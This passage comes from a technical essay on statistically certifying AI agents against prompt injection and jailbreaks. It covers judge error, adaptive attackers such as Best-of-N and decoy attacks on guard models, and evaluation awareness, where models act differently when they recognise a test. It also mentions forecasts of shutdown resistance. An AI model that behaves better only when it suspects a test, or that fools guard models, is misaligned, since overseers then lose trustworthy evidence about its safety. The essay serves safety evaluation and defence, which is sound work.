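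These figures describe hard cases, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. That excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. In the data of Wan and colleagues, by contrast, all eight judges agreed that 918 of the 1,040 responses were harmless. Because of this selection, *A Coin Flip for Safety* also can't give a judge's sensitivity over a whole test. People considered only 22% of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged to be harmful, so flags need a second review.

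Judging whether an agent carried out an injected task seems easier. *PISmith* (2026), a method for generating prompt injections, compared its judge with two human annotators on 200 cases. The annotators agreed with each other in every case and with the judge in 196. In the other four, the judge had counted a partial or ambiguous success as a success. *PISmith* gives 2% as an upper bound on the false-positive rate, but that figure is the four errors divided by all 200 cases, including the successful attacks. Dividing by only the unsuccessful attacks would give a higher observed rate, and an upper bound would have to be above that rate.

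The email company can often avoid using a model judge. A program can check whether the agent forwarded a file or deleted a message, regardless of how the agent describes what it did. But the program would miss subtler failures, such as a password leaked in the notes of a calendar invitation.

### Keeping the best of many samples

False alarms accumulate when an attacker makes many attempts at each request and the test counts a request as broken if the judge flags any response. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, the chance of at least one false flag in K independent failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a 1% false-positive rate per response and 50 attempts, 39.5% of requests would look broken even if the model never gave a harmful response.

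*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. This correction is rough because it ignores successes the judge missed and requests with several flagged responses. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

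The email company would have the same problem in its test of persistent attackers, where each trial is a sequence of 1,000 emails. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the judge would flag at least one email in 99% of harmless sequences. The 59 sequences would produce about 295 false flags, and people would have to review all of them.

### More judges and more ratings

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed,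 they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel's majority vote on every dataset.

Kohli's tasks did not involve attacks, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. For a certificate, sending a trial to human review if any judge on a panel flags it is better than majority voting. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of successful attacks. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only 0.8% of successes. With a correlation of 0.39, the beta-binomial model gives 6.6%. The panel's sensitivity is then about 93%, still clearly better than a single judge's 80%.

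Asking one model repeatedly helps even less, because repetition averages out the model's random errors but not its consistent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that ten ratings from one model are worth fewer than two independent ratings, based on 52,500 judgments in which seven open models compared each answer with a reference answer. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that treated the ratings as independent produced 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers, and none of the 42 intervals contained the value calculated from human labels.

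### Sensitivity can change under attack

Using a labelled sample to correct for the judge's errors assumes that the judge catches the same share of successes in the sample as in the test. The proportion of responses that are successes can differ between the two. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when half of the labelled responses are successes and only a few of the test responses are, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

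Attacks can change those error rates by changing what the responses look like. A judge that has learned from ordinary harmful answers may not recognise a harmful answer written in code, in another language or inside a story. The text can also mislead the judge. Kanwat's decoy attacks fooled guard models by imitating their questions, and an injected email could make the agent write a similar decoy for the judge to read.

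Attacks can also cause false alarms, where a failed attempt is counted as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, matching refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a model judge with detailed criteria gave 2.7%. In 31 of 50 final responses, one model only translated the request back into English.

The labelled sample should therefore contain successful attacks that use the same methods as the test, ideally against a similar agent. This is hardest for new attack methods, since the company has no successful examples to label.

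Development can lower the judge's sensitivity further, even if the attacks stay the same. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of attacks, and the judge always detects four fifths of these failures but never the rest. After the team fixes everything the judge flags, the agent fails on 1% of attacks. The judge detects none of these remaining failures, so the agent will pass a test of any length. A labelled sample from the old version would still show a sensitivity of 80%. The company can reduce this risk by using a different kind of judge for the final test. For example, if a language model guided development, the final judge could be a program that checks the mailbox. The company can also measure the final judge's sensitivity on successful attacks that people found without the development judge.

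## Attackers who adapt and attacks the test did not sample

Even with a perfect judge, 299 clean trials give the company a bound on the failure rate only for emails from its own attack program. Its customers will receive emails from attackers who choose attacks that work.

### Why a clean result does not carry over

Suppose the agent resists every injection except those in Welsh, which always succeed. The company's program writes in Welsh once in 100,000 emails, so the failure rate in the test is 0.001%, and the agent has a 99.7% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. Attackers then discover the weakness and write 99% of their emails in Welsh. The failure rate in use is now 99%, although the certificate was correct for the program's emails.

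The same construction works against any test. Kaur puts all the failures into a set of inputs that the test almost never produces but that make up nearly all of real use. A longer test would eventually include such inputs if the program ever produces them, but 10,000 trials would still miss the Welsh emails 90% of the time. Unless some assumption links the test to real use, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

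### Linking the test to real use

One useful assumption limits how much more often any attack can occur in use than in the test. Write Q(x) for the probability that the company's program produces email x, P(x) for the probability that a real attacker sends it, and h(x) for the probability that it succeeds. If no email is more than W times as likely in use as in the test, then P(x) ≤ W × Q(x) for every x, and therefore

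Σ P(x) × h(x) ≤ W × Σ Q(x) × h(x).

The left side is the failure rate in use, and the sum on the right is the failure rate in the test. To claim a 1% failure rate in use, the company has to certify a rate of 1%/W in the test, which takes about W times as many clean trials.

| W | Rate to certify in the test | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
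| 10 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The company's program uses its eight methods equally often. If real attackers use only these methods, in unknown proportions, and otherwise write the same kinds of emails, W is at most 8 and the company needs 2,396 clean trials. Testing each method separately with 299 clean trials gives the same protection and takes 2,392 in total. But attackers may also prefer certain goals. If they all use the same method for the same one of the fifty goals, W is 400 and the company needs about 120,000 clean trials. No finite W covers a method that the program never uses, so a claim about unseen families must still be based on the number of families tested.

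A company that knows what mix of attacks to expect can do better. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes recording how often each class of input occurs in use and re-weighting existing test results to match. Suppose 4% of role-play emails succeed and all other attacks fail. The failure rate is 0.5% in the company's equal mix, but 2% if attackers use role-play half the time. The company can estimate the real mix from attacks on its customers, though it will know mainly about the ones it caught.

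*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns false alarms from detectors of AI-written text, bounds the error rate in use by adding to the test rate instead of multiplying it. The failure rate in use is at most the test rate plus the total variation distance between the test and real distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. With a distance of 0.5%, the company could claim 1% after 598 clean trials, even if some real attacks never appear in its test. If one real attack in twenty uses a method that the program lacks, however, the distance is at least 5%, and this bound can't support the claim. The company also needs good grounds for its limit on the distance, and a small sample of real inputs can't provide them if the real distribution could be anything.

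When failures are rare, average similarity between test and use is weaker evidence than it looks. Two streams of email that differ in two messages per million are almost identical by any average measure, but if those two messages are attacks that always succeed, they can raise the failure rate from zero to 2 in a million. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that the level of harm that only one use in N exceeds can differ between test and use by any amount, even when two common measures of average distance are arbitrarily small.

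### How far benchmarks are from real queries

Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 in wording and 0.19 in meaning. Their average similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. By two other measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both doesn't bring a test much closer to real use.

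This result is unsurprising, because LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use and attack benchmarks are supposed to differ from ordinary use. The benchmarks could be far from ordinary queries and still close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether they are, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The measured similarities also can't give a value for W, which depends on the single attack whose frequency changes most.

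### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Attackers who learn which emails succeed can make W as large as the formula allows. Suppose they copy the company's program, try its emails on their own account, and send customers only the ones that succeed. If the failure rate in the test is p, each successful email is 1/p times as likely in use as in the test. W × p is then 1, so the formula allows a failure rate of 100%. Customers would experience roughly that rate.

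*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed sets of known attacks or general-purpose automated attacks not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and did not tightly limit computing power. They used several kinds of automated attacker and a competition with more than 500 people, and checked the successful attacks by hand to catch any that had only fooled the scoring.

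The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Three defences against injection let through as few as 1% or 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. PIGuard, the detector that scored well on the benchmark its developers trained it on, held up better than the other filters, but attackers still got past it 71% of the time. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that people would fail too.

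Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks probably arises because an adaptive attacker gets many attempts at each scenario, which raises the chance of at least one success even without any learning. The study doesn't separate this effect from adaptation, but that hardly matters for the email company, since its attackers can also try again. The twelve defences aren't a random sample, so the 90% figure doesn't predict how a thirteenth would perform. The results do show that a defence can have a near-zero failure rate on fixed attacks and still give almost no protection against adaptive ones.

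### One system, several failure rates

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, shows how much the measured failure rate depends on the attack procedure. Franco attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, with up to 7,826 harmful requests per procedure. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

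| Attack procedure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many rewritten prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
| One persuasive rewriting | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

With fixed disguises, 17 of 46,956 attempts succeeded against Fable 5. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.054%, low enough to claim a rate below 0.1%. The search's success rate was nearly 140 times as high, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because each of a request's six disguises counts as an attempt, whereas a whole search counts as one. Even if the 17 successes came from 17 different requests, the disguises broke only 0.22% of requests, and the search broke a share 23 times as large.

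The gap between models also depends on the attack procedure. Opus 4.8 was seven times as vulnerable as Fable 5 to persuasion but less than twice as vulnerable to the search. Much of the difference under search came from how often the models replied. Across the search and persuasion attacks, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response 91% of the time and Fable 5 only 56%. Among the search attacks that drew a response, the success rates were almost equal, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. A safety claim should still count a refusal as a success because it protects the user, but a version of Fable 5 that refused less might lose most of its lead.

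A measured failure rate depends on the attacker as well as the target. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two targets, and so treats each result as belonging to a pair of target and attacker. The higher rates for Fable 5.1 may partly reflect a stronger attacker. A statement such as "Fable 5 has a failure rate of 0.04%" is therefore incomplete unless it names the attack procedure, and a certificate for one procedure doesn't transfer to another.

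### Certifying campaigns at a stated budget

The company can still certify its agent against attackers who adapt if it counts each campaign as one trial. Within a campaign, the attacker can learn as much as the budget allows. If 59 independent campaigns all fail, the company can claim at 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such campaigns succeed. To claim fewer than 1%, it needs 299 independent campaigns with no successes.

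The company needs to define "such campaigns" by stating who the attackers are, how it recruited them, how many hours or attempts each gets, what they know about the defences, and what counts as success. It also has to keep the agent unchanged and stop the attackers from sharing notes.

A campaign with no successes in 200 attempts also had none in its first 100, so the bound holds for smaller budgets but not for larger ones. Franco found that successes came early, with about half of the successful searches against Fable 5 needing only one step. Those searches had only three steps, though, so they are weak evidence that larger budgets add little. In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, the attacker did far better with 200 attempts than with one.

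If each expert campaign costs $4,000, running 59 costs $236,000 and running 299 costs about $1.2 million. A good agent may also fail the test. If 1% of campaigns would succeed against it, it has only a 55% chance of passing a test that allows no successes in 59 campaigns. Allowing one success raises the chance of passing to 76% but requires 93 campaigns.

Weak attackers make the test easy to pass, so the value of the resulting claim depends on how good the attackers are. Even if they usually break systems known to be vulnerable, that is not enough to make their failures informative. Kaur gives the example of a team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns by this team shift the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of 7.6, which is less than the shift from one failed campaign by a team that breaks unsafe systems just as often but rarely breaks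 acceptable ones.

Even a sound 5% bound gives limited assurance when many people attack, because one successful attacker can publish the email that worked and others can copy it without running their own campaigns.

### Certifying a written distribution

The other option is to write down the whole distribution of attacks, including the attacker's rule for adapting. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* for conversations in which a user works towards dangerous information over several questions. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they collected 100 related questions and connected those with similar meanings. They defined several methods for drawing a sequence of questions. One draws questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak prompt, and others follow the connections. An adaptive method tends to move closer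 to the harmful goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

The statistics remain valid under the adaptive rule because the researchers fixed it in advance and each conversation starts afresh. They drew 50 conversations per goal and distribution and computed Clopper-Pearson intervals for the failure rate. Both models' failure rates depended on how the questions were chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median interval was 2.8% to 20.5% with random questions and 19.5% to 46.7% with the adaptive rule. For DeepSeek-R1, random questions caused failures more often than the adaptive rule did, with a median interval of 72.1% to 93.5%.

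The study's main purpose was to show that a risk is high, and fifty conversations are enough for that. Even with no failures, though, they give a one-sided upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, which is too high to show that the risk is low. The email company could use the same design with 299 conversations. The attacker could be a language model that writes each message in response to the last, as long as the company keeps the model and its instructions the same throughout the test. The claim would then cover a vast number of possible conversations, but only in the proportions that this attacker produces.

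### Audits with two opposed hypotheses

Human auditors rarely follow a written rule. They look at a few results, form a suspicion and test that. Zhou and colleagues ask what can follow from such an audit, and set up two hypotheses that can't both be true:

- The model's hypothesis is that the system meets a performance standard in every group of inputs above a minimum size.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, from some point within a budget of m cases, every group the auditor picks falls below the standard. In other words, the auditor will find a real weakness.

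The auditor uses e-processes to bet against both hypotheses. If the bet against the model's hypothesis succeeds, the audit has shown that a weak group exists, and if the bet against the auditor's hypothesis succeeds, the system has passed. Each bet can use the full permitted error of 5% because at most one hypothesis is true.

A pass shows that this auditor's strategy did not uncover a lasting weakness within the budget. It certifies robustness only if the auditor would eventually find a weak group whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for such an auditor, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, so rejecting one establishes the other. They also prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before case m, the last in the budget, because the auditor might still find a weakness on that case. Evidence of a weakness can end the audit at any time.

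In their simulations, they gave a model a flaw in one part of a science exam. Weak auditors, who followed fixed sampling plans, often missed the flaw and passed the model, but an auditor who knew where it was could reject the model after 15 to 25 cases. In a real system for extracting information from medical notes, overall agreement with human readers was 88%, above the 83% standard, but agreement in individual categories was as low as 58%. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

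With unlimited cases, the auditor can meet the condition of eventually finding any weakness by sampling at random and estimating performance from the results. For the email agent, this could take far more cases than any budget allows. The minimum group size is an even bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues used a minimum of 5% of inputs, but the Welsh emails were only one in 100,000, and an attacker needs only one email that works.

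*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) finds a similar asymmetry for attacks that paraphrase a text to fool a classifier. A successful search proves the classifier is vulnerable, but a failed search is informative only if every paraphrase the attacker could use is close enough to one that the search tried.

### Systems that recognise a test

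All the links between test and use so far depend on the agent treating the same email the same way in both. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies guarantees for systems that may decline to answer, explains that re-weighting can correct for a change in how often each kind of input occurs, but not for a change in outcomes when the inputs look the same. An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test causes this second kind of change, and it could pass a test of any length.

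Current models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of tests and real use and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and newer models from the same company did better. They did not test whether models consider this question unprompted or act on the answer.

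It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, 24% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% otherwise. Two other open models showed the same pattern, but obvious dangers might make models both more suspicious and more cautious. Experiments that change the suspicion provide better evidence, but their results differ. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about tests increased covert misbehaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on open models' answers.

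The effect can also go the other way. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave models the same 20 tasks and described them as a safety evaluation, a live conversation or neither. OLMo-3-Instruct gave harmful help in 3.6% of responses to the "evaluation" version and 7.1% of responses to the "live" version. Several other models refused more often when told the conversation was live. Most of the differences between models disappeared with a second judge, so this small pilot doesn't establish which direction the effect would take in any new system.

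Checking the model's reasoning for mentions of a test is useful, but finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges. The language model Beam mentioned tests about as often in its safety evaluations as in real use, except in the jailbreak evaluation, which is the most relevant to a claim about attacks.

An agent's suspicion does not always harm the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the environment. An injection email may look like a test wherever it arrives, and if that makes the agent careful, it will be just as careful in a customer's mailbox. But a mailbox with twelve messages, all from invented people, gives the agent a clue it would not have in real use, so any caution that results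 may not carry over.

The best remedy is to make the environment real. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was used to identify which records came from tests, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but also 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. Forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. This error arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough.

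To allow for an error of that size, the email company would need about 6,290 clean trials for its 1% claim, and the next error could be larger. Simulated deployment also measures ordinary use, in which few people attack. The company could combine it with attack testing by placing fresh attack emails in copies of real mailboxes, with customers' consent, and asking the underlying model to tell the copies from mailboxes in live use. If the model can't tell them apart even when asked, and isn't hiding the ability, it probably can't recognize the test and behave differently in it.

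## Failure rates too low to reach by counting

The email company may want a failure rate far below 1%. Its customers receive 200,000 injection emails a month, so even at a rate of one in a million, attackers would hijack an agent about once every five months. By the zero-failure formula, certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes 2,995,731 independent trials without a failure. At ten cents per trial, the test costs about $300,000. A large company could afford that if a program writes the attacks, but having experts write them at $20 each would add about $60 million. Certifying a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion trials, which would cost $300 million even if the attacks were free.

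Errors that hardly matter when the failure rate is 1% also determine the result at these much lower rates. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses would raise about 15,000 false alarms in three million trials, and people would have to review them all.

### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers met the same limit in aircraft software, where the usual standard for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot demonstrate such a rate in any practical time. By the rule of three, demonstrating it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

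Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an engineer starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Likewise, under a uniform prior, an email agent with n clean trials resists the next m attacks with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). It would need about 3.8 million clean trials for a 95% chance of resisting all 200,000 injection emails in one month. A more optimistic prior would lower this number, but it would need a justification.

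Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is the product of their small individual failure rates. But nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without the testing this method was meant to avoid. The same objection would apply if the email company had a filter that misses one attack in 1,000 and an agent that fails on one attack in 1,000, and multiplied the two rates to claim one in a million. The attacks that pass the filter may also be the ones the agent handles worst. If the agent fails on 20% of them, the combined rate is 200 in a million.

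The company can check the combined rate by counting, and the filter makes this cheaper. An email that the filter blocks counts as a clean trial, no matter what the agent would have done with it. The company can therefore put three million emails through the filter and run the agent only on the 3,000 or so that get past. If filtering costs a hundredth of a cent per email, the test costs about $600 instead of $300,000. The exact bound still applies, because the company skips running the agent only on emails whose outcome it already knows.

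### The feasibility boundary

Kaur turns the limit of counting into a formula. Suppose an unsafe system has failure rate p and an acceptable one has a lower rate, r × p. After n clean trials, the odds that the system is unsafe shrink by the factor

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

Let τ be the factor that the evaluator requires, such as 0.1 if the odds have to fall to a tenth, and let N be the largest number of trials that the evaluator can afford. Setting n = N and solving for p gives the boundary:

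p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

Below this failure rate, even zero failures in the largest test that can feasibly be run is evidence too weak to certify a system. The table gives this rate for the case where an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Largest affordable test | Odds must halve | Odds must fall to a tenth | Odds must fall to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trials | 0.14% | 0.46% | 0.92% |
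| 100,000 trials | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10 million trials | 1 in 7.2 million | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

Kaur uses an illustrative ceiling of 100,000 trials and concludes that no benchmark of feasible size can certify harms too rare for that many trials to bound. For those harms, Kaur argues, developers should rely on other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. The reasoning is sound, but the ceiling is an assumption about budgets, and a company that can write and score attacks automatically can run well over 100,000 trials.

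The formula also assumes independent trials and a fixed judging rule. A stricter judge that counts borderline responses as failures raises p, possibly above the boundary, but the claim is then about a milder kind of failure. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of any particular harm is below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of how often the worst harms occur.

Kaur also says the boundary would move if someone showed that, for rare failures, adaptive attacks need fewer trials than the usual number, which grows in proportion to 1/p. Kaur expects adaptation to make matters worse if the model recognises tests and follows one strategy in all of them, since extra trials would then add little information, but admits this argument is not a proof.

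If an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one, a single failure nearly doubles the odds that the system being tested is unsafe. This holds even when the number of trials is far below the boundary, where a run without failures is almost no evidence that the system is safe.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

One way to get more from each trial is to measure how close an attack came to working. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour in one random response. Their method has five steps:

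1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries in deployment.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, by sampling many responses or by computing the probability of one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
5. To forecast the highest score among n queries, set S = 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

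The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns. The tail of one pattern, the Gumbel distribution, becomes a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 emails. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of the 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If every further tenfold increase in emails does the same, the worst of 10,000 emails has a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. The company can make this forecast even if it has never seen an attack succeed in an ordinary test.

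Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

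The forecasts were too low 34% of the time for misuse, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a second set of experiments, on whether models choose actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, the forecasts were too low about 22% to 24% of the time. They are best guesses with no coverage guarantee, whereas an upper bound with 95% confidence may be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

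Instead of running more trials, the method assumes that the tail beyond the sample continues the line through the ten highest scores. It also assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the sample and that attackers don't adapt. The method would fail on the agent that always falls for Welsh emails. If the program writes in Welsh once in 100,000 emails, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no Welsh emails, in which case the ten highest scores give no sign of the problem.

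To check a forecast, the company can fit the line on 1,000 emails and compare its prediction with the highest probability among 100,000 new ones. The new emails would include at least one in Welsh 63% of the time. For a forecast about ten million emails, the company would still have to trust the line from 100,000 emails to ten million without a check. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test.

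### From 100 attempts to 1,000

SABER, the method that Feng and colleagues built on the beta-binomial model, forecasts the attack success rate at N, written ASR(N). A target with success rate θ per attempt survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the model's Beta distribution of success rates, with parameters α and β, gives the share of targets that survive:

1 − ASR(N) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)],

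where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, adding α inside the gamma function multiplies it by about N^α. The second bracket is therefore close to N^(−α), which gives a power law:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

A small α means that many targets are very resistant, so the surviving share falls slowly. The version of SABER that usually worked best starts from the share measured after n attempts and uses the power law only for the remainder:

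1 − ASR(N) ≈ [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α.

In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted α was 0.37, so ten times as many attempts should divide the surviving share by 10^0.37, or about 2.3. From 100 attempts per target, SABER forecast a success rate of 89.4% at 1,000 attempts, and the actual rate was 92.6%.

Feng and colleagues ran twelve such tests, combining three attack methods, two models and two judges, with 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests to establish the true values. The average error at 1,000 attempts was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and results table, though its introduction gives 1.25. A simpler method that treats every target unbroken after 100 attempts as unbreakable had an average error of 12.04 points.

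Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction for an error, and the worst was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues also derive confidence intervals, but these have the stated coverage only if the Beta distribution is right and the sample is large. The Beta distribution passed their statistical check in nine of the twelve tests.

A bigger problem for low failure rates is that the tests provide little evidence about agents that attackers hardly ever break, because the true success rates at 1,000 attempts ranged from 72% to 100%. If the email agent resists all 100 attempts on every target, the best-fitting distribution puts every success rate at zero, so SABER forecasts no successes for any N. At the other extreme, the basic formula implies that enough attempts will break every target. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a parameter for targets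 that nobody can break, but a short test isn't enough to distinguish those from very resistant ones.

The company could set aside some targets, run 1,000 attempts on each, and compare the results with a forecast based on the other targets. The test should include attackers who learn between attempts, since SABER assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

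Jones and colleagues' method requires the elicitation probabilities of individual queries, which are often too small to measure by ordinary sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that a standard test misses many of these small probabilities. They gave five models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they instead randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the judge flagged at least one response as harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these flags are probably false alarms.

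To measure small probabilities with fewer responses, they use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by steering it, which means adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then sample k responses from the copy and correct for the change:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

Here P(x) is the probability of response x under the original model, Q(x) is its probability under the copy, and h(x) is 1 if the judge flags the response and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

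This estimate equals the true probability on average, provided the copy can produce every response the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in some of the original model's word probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first part of a response. Their method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

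An estimate that is correct on average doesn't necessarily give a confidence bound. Suppose the email agent openly obeys an injection once in a million runs and quietly leaks a password in a calendar note once in 10,000. The steered copy obeys openly half the time but leaks quietly only once in 100,000 runs. In 99.5% of tests with 500 runs, no quiet leak appears and the estimate is about one in a million, a hundred times too low. In nearly all the others, one leak appears with a weight of 10, making the estimate about 2%, which is about 200 times too high. The estimates average to the true rate, but almost every company that ran this test would conclude that its agent was far safer than it is.

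The company therefore assumes, instead of running the missing trials, that the copy fails in all the important ways the original does. It could guard against this assumption being wrong by taking half of its samples from the original agent. But a failure that the copy never produces would appear only in that half, so ruling it out at a rate of one in a million would again take three million samples from the original.

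Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per request, but left out requests where none of those responses was harmful. The check is therefore weak evidence that the method is accurate for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, such as one estimate of five in a trillion. The company could add a check that needs less computation, which is to collect failures that people found without the steered copy and compute P(x)/Q(x) for each. A ratio well above 1 would mean the copy makes this kind of failure rarer, so estimates made with the copy could easily miss it.

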